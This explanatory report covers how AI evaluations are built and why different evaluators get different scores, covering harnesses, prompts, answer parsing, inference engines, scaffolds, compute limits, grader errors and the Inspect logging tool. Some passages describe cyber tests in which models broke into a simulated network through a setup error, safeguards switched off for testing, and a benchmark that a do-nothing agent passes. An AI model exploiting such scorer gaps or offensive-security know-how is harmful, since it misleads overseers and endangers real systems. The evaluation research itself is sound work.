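# Standardizing AI evaluations so that regulators can rely on them

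## What an AI evaluation consists of and what it means to reproduce one

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to decide when a new one needs stronger safeguards. Regulators have begun to rely on them too. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the general-purpose models that pose the most serious risks. Under the timetable in the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026.

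Regulators can rely on a test result only if it means roughly the same thing whoever produced it. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues pointed out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) that the EU made evaluation a legal duty before anyone had standards for doing it well ("GPAI" is general-purpose AI). Governments, standards bodies and developers have since proposed shared software, official guidance, technical standards, reporting forms and joint tests. All of these are meant to specify the same few components of an evaluation.

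### The parts of an evaluation

GPQA-Diamond is one of the simplest serious AI tests. It is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, each with four options. An evaluator sends the questions to a model, records the letters it picks and reports the percentage correct. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI examined this test and found that evaluators have choices to make at nearly every step.

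The first component of an AI evaluation is the model being tested. A product name is not enough to identify it, because developers keep several versions of a model with different fine-tuning, tools and safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled the cyber safeguards for the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and warned that the results therefore do not describe the models as the public gets them.

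The evaluator also needs access to the model, usually through an online programming interface (an API) that the developer or another company hosts. Settings sent through an API can fail to reach the model correctly. When Epoch accessed OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on Amazon's servers through the reseller OpenRouter, the instruction about how hard to reason did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

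Epoch compared four harnesses, the software that gives a model the tasks, collects its output and scores it. They use the same 198 questions with different prompts. One prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, and another specifies the exact format of the last line. The default temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, was 0 in one harness, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth. Even at a temperature of 0, the output is not fully predictable, because how the host batches requests can change it.

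A scaffold is the code around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. GPQA-Diamond does not need one, but tests of software engineering or hacking do, so in those tests the evaluator measures the scaffold along with the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" for roughly what others call the scaffold.

The next component is the scorer, the rule, program, person or model that marks an output. For GPQA-Diamond, it is usually a few lines of code that search the reply for an answer letter, so a correct answer in an unexpected format can be marked wrong. Evaluators often use a second language model to judge essays or open-ended advice, which adds another model version, prompt and set of sampling settings.

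The last component is the summary statistic, which here is the share of correct answers. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of that score is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With *p* = 0.77 and *n* = 198, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either way. Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread it could not distinguish from noise.

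Recording all these details is tedious but possible. For *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build climate models, the researchers published each system's scaffold and access route, fixed one host for every model they reached through OpenRouter, and used the same prompts, graders and software image throughout. They also released checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. The published details show that Claude Fable 5.1 ran in version 2.1.270 of the scaffold Claude Code, while Claude Opus 5 ran in version 2.1.223. A leaderboard would not show this difference, and it is unclear whether the difference affected the results.

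### Who runs evaluations, and why their results need to agree

Developers test their own models as first-party evaluators. The government institutes AISI, in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the United States, also test them. Private organizations such as Irregular, METR and Apollo Research run their own tests, sometimes with special access from the developer. Academics build many of the benchmarks that other evaluators use. For example, AISI and CAISI included Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench in their joint tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Paskov and colleagues count at least three parties that may run an evaluation under the AI Act: the developer, the Commission's AI Office, and independent experts acting for that office.

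A regulator may therefore hold several results for one model, from parties with different interests. These results can differ without anyone making a scoring error, because the parties may choose different benchmarks. In CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model looked roughly level with the leading American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen for its own technical report. It lagged behind them on benchmarks from CAISI's suite that DeepSeek had not reported. CAISI had committed to its suite beforehand, so it had not picked tests by their results. An official who saw only one of the two reports would judge how close DeepSeek was to the frontier differently depending on which one it was.

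Different evaluators can get similar scores when the test is simple and they all use the same one. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for their top models with scores from its own runs and found no significant differences. However, GPQA has so few questions that a significance test would miss a gap of a few points.

### Four qualities of a good evaluation

Paskov and colleagues proposed four qualities that standards should protect: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The first three also appear in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice that covers the riskiest general-purpose models. Developers who sign it promise that the model evaluations in their full risk assessments will have all three.

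Internal validity under the Code requires results to be as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them. A developer might show this by using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, reading through what the model did, or re-running the test under varied conditions. Even well-known benchmarks can fail this requirement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, were broken. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions and others passed incomplete ones, so it is hard to tell whether the scores were too low or too high. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

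External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the test. Under the Code, results should be calibrated well enough to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour elsewhere. Developers may show this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and where it departs from real conditions. Paskov and colleagues cite Meta's evaluation of Llama 3 as one that lacked external validity. Meta tested how readily the model complied with harmful requests, but the evaluation did not account for the fact that anyone who downloads the model can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

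Reproducibility, in the Code's glossary, is the ability to get consistent results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can check a result or build on it. The glossary lists three kinds of evidence for it:

- successful peer review, or successful reproduction by independent third parties;
- secure release to the AI Office of enough of the data, code, documentation, computing environment and elicitation techniques (elicitation being the effort to bring out a model's full ability);
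- use of publicly available APIs, technical evaluation standards and tools.

These examples are joined by "and/or", but they are far from equal. An independent reproduction is evidence that someone got the result again, while a package of code and data only makes it possible to try. Public tools just make the attempt easier, and a developer could point to them even if no outsider had ever rerun the test.

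Portability is how easily another organization can run the same evaluation on its own systems. A well-documented test is not portable if it runs only on its developer's internal software. Paskov and colleagues wanted evaluations to be close to "plug and play", independent of any particular model or agent design. The Code does not require this, although its mention of public tools suggests a similar aim. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), a later collection of recommended practices, does not include portability among its aims either. The omission matters because a regulator with a small technical staff will probably never check a test that takes months to install.

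### What "reproducible" can mean

People who call an evaluation reproducible can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The most modest form of reproduction is for the same team to repeat its own result. Even this can fail for reasons outside the team's control. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), researchers had language models grade school essays, three times per essay. The API did not let them fix the random seed, so they kept every request and reply as the permanent record. Then one provider restricted access to an old model between the Portuguese and English halves of the study, so that model has no English results. A finding can also change while the model outputs stay exactly the same. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers ranked eight model variants, then audited their own ranking and identified choices of analysis,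 specification and instrumentation that could change a headline finding.

Repeating an evaluation also does not reduce the uncertainty about how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. A model that always got the same 152 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions right would score 76.8% on every run, but its score on other such questions would still be uncertain by about 6 points either way.

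The Code's definition is mostly about whether another team can get the same result. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project, and compared their scores with the official ones item by item. On the WikiFact benchmark, about 92% of the individual scores matched, which is roughly what random sampling would produce. On another, the local and official runs had no test items in common, so this comparison was impossible. In other cases, answers were empty or truncated. Two average scores can be close even when the underlying results have many of these problems, which is a good reason for a regulator to ask for item-level records as well as the headline score.

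The Code's definition of reproducibility doesn't cover comparisons between results from different setups, because it holds the code and conditions fixed. Yet the Code relies on such comparisons when it lets a developer skip outside evaluation if, among other conditions, its model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks than a reference model whose risks count as acceptable. The most useful guidance on making these comparisons is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of ten governments and the institutes they fund to test AI. It recommends that evaluators always score outputs the same way, but says the right way to generate outputs depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse, so using the same prompt for both can hide what the second model can do. OpenAI similarly distinguishes a controlled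 comparison of systems from an estimate of one system's best performance. A score obtained for one purpose can mislead if someone uses it for the other.

Results from different tests can support the same ranking of two models, but the size of the gap on one test doesn't apply to another. AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for the earlier Chinese model GLM-5.2. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, used a different test, CyScenarioBench, and also found Kimi K3 more capable than GLM-5.2.

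Repeating an evaluation does not show whether its score reflects performance in real use. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers of open-source software review 296 AI-written code changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic scorer, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had merged). The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, so METR does not conclude that the results show a limit on their ability. Still, an agent that scores 60% on the benchmark would not necessarily fix 60% of real problems. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the model a head start in AISI's network test. The model broke in on all 12 attempts, and these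 identical results could not have revealed the error.

τ-bench tests AI agents on customer service. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and refuse. The scorer checks whether the airline's database ends in the right state, which here is its original state because a refusal changes nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) points out that an agent that does nothing therefore passes this task. Across the airline tasks, it scores 38%. Evaluators often report both the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds and the chance that all *k* succeed. For most agents the gap between the two widens as *k* grows, but for the agent that does nothing both stay at 38%.

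## Why two evaluators get different scores for the same model

Different evaluators often give the same model different scores, even on the same benchmark. An agent that does nothing would be an exception, because it would score 38% on τ-bench no matter who ran the test.

### LLaMA 65B on MMLU

In 2023, people who followed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. The benchmark was MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company, which runs the leaderboard, put several models through three harnesses: the original code from the researchers who built MMLU, Stanford's HELM, and the harness of the non-profit EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used. These are four of the results, in percent:

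| Model | HELM | EleutherAI harness | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

LLaMA 65B scored 14.9 points lower with the EleutherAI harness than with HELM, and lost its lead over Falcon 40B. GPT-NeoX 20B scored almost 8 points higher with the harness, so no fixed correction would convert one evaluator's scores into another's.

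Sampling error cannot explain the 14.9 points. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions. If the two runs had each drawn their own questions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.637 \times 0.363}{14000}+\frac{0.488 \times 0.512}{14000}} \approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6 percentage points. The gap is about 25 times that. Even with only 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the gap nearly seven times as large. The calculation is also generous to chance, because both harnesses used the same questions, and a lucky or unlucky set would have moved both scores in the same direction.

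The harnesses differed in how they read the model's answer. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The original code looked only at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the largest. If the model's most likely next word was "Zygote", it still got the point as long as the right letter beat the other three. HELM made the model produce text, so "Zygote" would have been wrong. EleutherAI's harness compared whole answers, letter and text together. For an answer with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$, it computed

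$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

and picked the answer with the highest total. Every extra token can only lower the total, so long answers are at a disadvantage unless the evaluator divides by length.

The prompts differed too. EleutherAI's version left out the line that names the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. Hugging Face didn't vary the prompt and the scoring separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference in scores.

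It's also unclear which method is best. Restricting the model to four letters may help weak models too much, and developers of closed models do not always reveal the probabilities this method needs. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their harness to follow the original code, so "MMLU on the EleutherAI harness" can mean either of two tests, depending on the version.

### Tasks and prompts

Evaluators can get different results by choosing different benchmarks, as CAISI and DeepSeek did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. They can also use different questions from the same benchmark without noticing.

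This happened in the HELM rerun in *Every Eval Ever*, a project to store evaluation results in a common format. The rerun used three fairly old open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. *Every Eval Ever* matched its items to the official ones by content, using a code computed from each prompt and its correct answer. This worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark and failed only on Entity-Matching, which uses pairs of product listings.

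For that benchmark, HELM builds a table of candidate pairs, draws 1,000 of them with a fixed random seed and numbers them by position. The order of the rows depended on the version of pandas, the software library that builds the table. The official run and the rerun used different versions, so the same seed picked different pairs. Both runs had the same 1,000 identification numbers, but each number referred to a different pair in the rerun, so matching the runs by number would have compared answers to unrelated questions.

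The wording and layout of the prompt can also change a score. Many evaluators put a few solved examples before each question to show the model what an answer looks like. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders. Its score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, with a standard error of only about 1.5 points, and the examples' natural order gave the lowest score. Five orders on one small model are weak evidence of the typical effect, though, and when Epoch AI changed the prompt for gpt-oss, it found no effect it could distinguish from noise.

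Some prompts are faulty. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that the prompt in CyberMetric shows the answer format with a literal placeholder. Four of the ten models misread it. Two mostly returned nothing, one copied the placeholder, and one continued writing the instructions. All four gave valid answers once the auditors removed the placeholder. SecEval, also in the audit, has 927 questions with several correct options, but some are worded as if there were only one. Eight models gave a single option on between 10% and 33% of the 927 questions, and the scorer gives no partial credit.

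### Reading the answer

A harness then has to find the answer in the model's output. Verma isolated this step by having Qwen3-8B solve the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, once, and then scoring the same saved text with three different rules:

- taking the last number anywhere in the response gave 90.4%;
- taking the number after the marker "####" gave 87.9%;
- looking for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, and otherwise taking the last number, gave 54.6%.

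The marker rule missed answers that the model wrote further down, and the phrase rule often matched an intermediate step. All three rules seem reasonable, so an evaluator who used only one might never suspect a problem. The cybersecurity audit found a similar fault in an extractor that took the first option letter in the model's explanation as its answer. This error produced a 48-point gap between the model and comparable models.

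Evaluators also have to extract the answer in a way that suits the prompt. Verma gave Qwen3-14B 1,000 MMLU questions under four configurations. Three scored between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth wrapped the question in the model's chat format but still looked for the answer letter at the first position of the reply, where the model did not reliably put it. That configuration scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The gap between this method and reading the answer from the model's written reply was much smaller on other models, at 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. A harness checked on one model can therefore fail on another.

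*dQwen3.5* (2026), which presents a family of language models, re-scored rival models under its own protocol and compared 18 results with the published ones. The median difference was about 2 points. Two coding results differed by roughly 13 points because the original scripts generated or processed the answers differently. For example, Dream-7B's published score on the HumanEval coding benchmark was 57.9%, but its rerun score was 44.5%.

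### Random sampling and what a seed controls

At any temperature above 0, two runs of the same test can differ by chance. The WikiFact benchmark in HELM, which tests factual knowledge, uses a temperature of 1.0 and asks for five completions per item. Suppose a run has probability $p$ of getting an item right. Two independent runs then agree on that item with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

With $p = 0.04$, this comes to 92%, about the level of agreement in the *Every Eval Ever* rerun. Almost all of that agreement would consist of both runs getting the item wrong. So 92% agreement here is weaker evidence of reproducibility than it sounds. (The model is only approximate: the official records kept one completion per item, while the rerun kept five.)

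A model's average score usually varies less between runs than its score on a single task. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can organize scattered information, includes three identical runs of GPT-5.6 Terra. The average scores differed by at most 0.4 points, but the score on a single task changed by an average of 5.9 points between two runs. A regulator interested in one dangerous task should therefore be less confident in the score for that task than in the average score.

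A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and fixing it makes the program repeat the same draws. This controls the random choice of tokens if the software and hardware compute the same probabilities each time. It also controls any random choice of questions or order of examples if the data arrive in the same order, which they did not in Entity-Matching. Evaluators who fix the same seed can still get different scores because they use a different benchmark, prompt wording, parser, serving software, scaffold or compute budget, or because they make mistakes in scoring.

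### Serving software and numerical effects

At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the seed has almost no effect. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr used this setting in *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) to isolate the effect of the inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates its output. They ran five open models on five engines and a reference implementation, with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware. They ran each configuration with twelve seeds, and on three of the four benchmarks most scores did not vary between seeds.

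Changing the engine had a much larger effect. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K in the reference implementation and 61.9% in Ollama, a gap of 16.6 points. Qwen3 4B's GSM8K scores varied by less than half a point across engines. Safety results also depended on the engine, with the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards varying by 8.9 points.

Pape and colleagues traced the differences to two kinds of cause. Some came from the engines' different default settings for processing the model's probabilities, which an evaluator can correct. The rest came from methods that make the engines faster. These methods can change the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round as they add, the total can change slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards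 may change too. Average scores can hide much of this. For the DeepSeek model, Ollama and the reference implementation gave different answers to 27% of the GSM8K questions, although their accuracy differed by much less.

However, the order of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. In the exception, one model led another by five questions out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond with one engine and trailed it by one question with a different engine, and both gaps were too small to mean much.

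The HELM rerun revealed a cruder serving problem. On a synthetic reasoning benchmark, the official records for Pythia-6.9B contain only empty answers and zero scores. The model had written something each time, but its output began with a line break, which HELM treated as a stop signal, discarding everything after it. The official run had gone through the hosting company Together.ai. The rerun used the model directly and produced non-empty answers, some of which earned credit. Other small differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and the records were not detailed enough to explain them.

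A host may also serve a compressed copy of a model to save memory. Verma compared Qwen3-14B with a compressed copy, which scored 0.7 points lower on MMLU, 0.6 higher on GSM8K and 3.0 lower on HumanEval, where 3 points is only five problems. A compressed Mistral-7B scored higher than the original on all three. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that compression generally lowers scores, but an evaluator should still record which copy it tested.

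### Scaffolds

An agent's test score also depends on the scaffold, which many papers in this area call the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven agent benchmarks onto a common scaffold, kept each benchmark's tasks and success criteria, and compared the results with the originally reported scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a database test rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, apparently because the new scaffold let it call tools in a structured format instead of writing commands as text that the old parser often couldn't read. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores fell by 11 to 36 points on the three parts of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

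The ranking of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo also reversed on τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o originally won by 61.2% to 20.0%, but on the common scaffold GPT-3.5-Turbo won by 55.7% to 28.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. GPT-4o stayed ahead on the airline tasks, by 44.0% to 38.0%.

A common scaffold can still favor some models over others. If a much older model beats GPT-4o by 27 points, the most likely explanation is that the scaffold suits GPT-4o badly. The original figures also came from the benchmarks' own reports, not new runs, so other things may have changed besides the scaffold. The results show that the choice of scaffold can matter a great deal, but they don't show which ranking is right.

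When a test uses the live web, the environment also changes, so an evaluator who repeats the test a year later is giving a somewhat different one. GPT-4o-mini originally scored 84.1% on one web research test. It scored 30.6% on the common scaffold with the live web, and 68.3% when Zhu and colleagues replaced the web with saved pages. Some live pages had disappeared, and others blocked automated visitors or buried the text in advertising. But the saved pages came from the benchmark's own reference sources, so they probably made the task easier too.

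On the common scaffold, the share of Agent-SafetyBench interactions that the scorer judged safe fell by about 10 points for Llama-3.1-70B (to 21.0%) and about 14 points for Qwen2.5-72B (to 22.9%). Zhu and colleagues think the common scaffold let the models carry out more of their intended actions, including unsafe ones. If so, a scaffold that hinders a model can make it look safer than it is. For a regulator, that error is worse than underestimating how well the model does ordinary tasks such as booking flights.

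Other studies put the usual effect at anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points:

| Study | What it compared | Difference for the same model |
|---|---|---|
| *InfoOrgBench* | nine models | at most 2.3 points for seven of them, 5.3 at most |
| *TxBench-PP* (2026) | the scaffold Pi against Claude Code and Codex, on drug research | 4.4 and 5.5 points in Pi's favour |
| *OfficePrism* (2026) | ten models in five scaffolds, on office work | median range of 8.6 points |
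| *Harness-Bench* (2026) | seven scaffolds, on general tasks | 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for Qwen |

These figures aren't directly comparable. The range between the best and worst of five or seven scaffolds includes some luck and tends to grow with the number of scaffolds, even if they are all equally good. *TxBench-PP* accounts for this with confidence intervals of 1.2 to 7.8 points for the comparison with Claude Code and 1.2 to 9.8 points for the one with Codex. In *InfoOrgBench*, the differences between scaffolds are mostly close to the variation between repeated runs, while the models' average scores span 27 points. In that test, at least, the model mattered far more than the scaffold.

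### Compute budgets

Evaluators also decide how much a model may write, how many steps it may take and how many attempts it gets. Verma varied the output limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. With a limit of 8 tokens, the model scored 0.08%, because the limit cut off every answer. With 256 tokens, it scored 51.6%, and the limit still cut off 59% of the answers. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2%, and almost every answer was complete. In another sweep, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens did not improve the score and lengthened the average answer by only 3 tokens.

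An evaluator can easily set the token limit too low by accident, because a limit that suits one model can be far too low for another that reasons at length before answering. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B used the entire 256-token limit on reasoning and scored 8.4%. This problem is easy to detect if the evaluator reports how many answers hit the limit.

For agents, the limit is more often a number of steps or hours. Zhu and colleagues set a limit of 20 steps, but the average step count exceeds 20 in several of their tests, so the limit can't have worked the same way in all of them. Running out of steps accounted for 32% of GPT-5-mini's failures. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with a limit of eight hours for most of them. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly hit its maximum output length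 and returned no valid answer. It solved the same problem in a separate run without web access, so the failure is weak evidence about its knowledge of physics.

The number of attempts can matter as much. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol four attempts at each question in a corrected set from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The model averaged 78.7% per attempt but solved 91.4% of the questions at least once. The higher number may be the relevant one for a risk assessment if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognize a success.

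### Scorer errors

Sometimes a model's answer is marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, the best agent was GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's scaffold Codex. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that it had made errors on several problems, but when they consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the physicists' solutions. After the corrections, all of Astra's answers to those problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

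Checking only the answers that disagree with the key can miss mistakes that the agent and the expert both made. That seems unlikely here, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. A more practical concern is that two of the questions did not fully specify their conventions. Chandra and colleagues adjusted the key to accept the conventions that the agents had used in their runs. Another evaluator might mark a model wrong for making a different, equally reasonable choice.

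In a study of six physics benchmarks by Ansari and colleagues, physicists reviewed 308 cases in which a model had apparently failed. They attributed 194 of these failures to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so these proportions don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

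One of the grader's errors was on a question about the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight $P$. The model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the answer key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$. These are equal, but the grader compared the form of the expressions and gave the model zero. A question from the benchmark CritPt was faulty because it did not say which of two standard conventions to use for the energy of a magnetic system, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

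In 2026, two evaluators reported very different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on CritPt. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported 32.3% on 70 questions. Ansari and colleagues got 82.6% on 56 of those questions, before repairing any of the wording. They let the model use tools and, lacking the official answer key, derived their own. The choice of questions explains at most part of the gap, because the model would still have scored about 66% on the full set if it had failed all 14 omitted questions. At least 34 points must therefore come from something else, such as the tools, the answer key or the grading, but Ansari and colleagues could not say how much each contributed without the official key.

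## Shared evaluation software: Inspect and other open-source harnesses

Many differences between evaluators' scores arise because each evaluator wrote its own code, and these would mostly disappear if everyone used the same code. Several groups have published open-source harnesses that make this possible. AISI released one, Inspect, in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs.

### How Inspect runs a task

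An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the questions or challenges, each with a correct answer or guidance for grading. The solver produces an answer to each item, either with a single call to the model or with an agent that takes many steps. The scorer grades the answer. Tests of agents also need tools, such as a command line, and a sandbox, which isolates the agent's commands from the evaluator's systems.

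The tutorial in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation has a small example that uses all of these parts. It is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the agent has to find a short piece of text (the flag) hidden on a Linux machine. A run goes like this:

1. Inspect reads the list of challenges. Each has a prompt, some files and the correct flag.
2. It starts a Docker container, which is a packaged Linux system with its own files and programs, and copies in the files for the challenge.
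3. The solver, a built-in agent called react, gives the model its instructions and two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python.
4. The model asks for a command, Inspect runs it in the container and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer.
5. After a wrong answer the model can try again, up to three attempts in total. Inspect stops the attempt at 30 messages.
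6. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag, and Inspect writes everything to a log.

Even this toy example includes several decisions that affect the score. If the model runs one command at a time, 30 messages allow only about 14 commands, because each command uses one message for the request and one for the output. A score with three attempts is not comparable to a score with one. The scorer is lenient, since it would pass an answer that listed the right flag among several wrong ones.

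Inspect has a scorer for free-form answers that uses a language model to judge whether they are correct. By default, the judge is the model under test, so when an evaluator compares two models, each model grades its own answers. Inspect also lets the evaluator choose a fixed grader, and anyone comparing models should probably do so.

### What a second evaluator needs

Inspect writes a log for every run, and the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* reference lists its fields. They cover most of what another evaluator would need to repeat the exercise:

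| What to match | In the flag exercise | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Code | the task's code and the version of Inspect | the code's commit (its exact saved version), a warning about unsaved changes, package versions |
| Challenges | which challenges ran | dataset name and location, item IDs, each prompt and correct answer |
| Container | the Linux system that the agent explored | the type of sandbox and an optional configuration file |
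| Model | the exact version, and the server that hosted it | model name, any non-default server address, model-specific arguments |
| Settings | temperature, instructions, tools, three attempts | generation settings and the solver's parameters |
| Limits | 30 messages, plus any cap on tokens, time or cost | all of these, including changes made during the run |
| Scorer | the rule for matching the flag | scorers and their arguments, and any separate grader model |

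The container is the weakest entry in the table because its configuration file usually contains instructions for building a Linux system, and instructions that install the latest version of some program will produce a different system next year. A second evaluator needs the built image, or at least the checksum that identifies it. Inspect has an option to use only existing images and to fail if one is missing, which prevents an accidental rebuild.

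Evaluation results can also depend on the exact version of Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute released *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) on May 20, and its package page still classes the software as beta. By October 28, Inspect had reached version 0.3.286. According to the institute's change log, that release changed Inspect to read files from Docker containers as the container's ordinary user, so code that needs administrator access now has to request it. A scorer written for an older version could therefore fail to open the file it is supposed to check, and the agent might lose credit for a correct solution.

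If a dataset has no item IDs of its own, Inspect numbers the items in order, and these numbers become unreliable if someone shuffles the data. HELM's Entity-Matching benchmark had this problem. Inspect's logs contain the full text of each item, so an evaluator can still match items across two runs by their text.

The model is harder to identify precisely, because the log contains only what the evaluator requested and what came back. By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model and for any errors, though the evaluator can choose to save them all. Even with every call saved, the evaluator would have to ask the provider to fully solve a problem like Epoch AI's lost reasoning setting. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* guide explains that Inspect keeps the ID of each request to OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers, except in batch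 mode, so that the provider can look up the request.

Inspect can also resume an interrupted run from its log. The resumed run keeps the items that the first run had completed, so it is not a replication. Resuming can also be dangerous because it runs whatever code the log points to, and the guide warns users to do this only with logs they trust. A regulator can read a log it receives from a developer, but should resume the run only on an isolated machine, if at all.

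The guide also describes a function for correcting scores, which preserves the original score and records who changed it and why. This is useful for honest corrections, but the log is an ordinary file, so its owner could still edit it dishonestly without using the function.

### Recording the test environment

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, illustrates why the record of an evaluation should include its environment. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) presents the results for this test, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The models had no login credentials, but as Thesis9 explains, a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, which effectively put them in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold.

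Suppose another institute wanted to check this result. If it built the network from AISI's design documents, it would leave out the mistake and end up with a harder test. The model might then do worse, and the two institutes could compare their prompts, settings and limits without finding the reason. If the second institute copied AISI's machines exactly, it would reproduce the mistake along with the result. In both cases, it needs to know what the agent could actually reach when the run began, which differs from what the design specified. The evaluator can check this from the agent's starting machine before the first run and save the findings with the log.

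Anyone repeating the test would have to match more than the starting access. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions from AISI's technical report. The systems had security updates from before September 2026. One Windows protection was off because it worked badly with the simulation software. Automated protection was running, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. An institute that rebuilt the network in 2027 with the latest updates would be running a different test under the same name.

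The model version needs the same care. AISI used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

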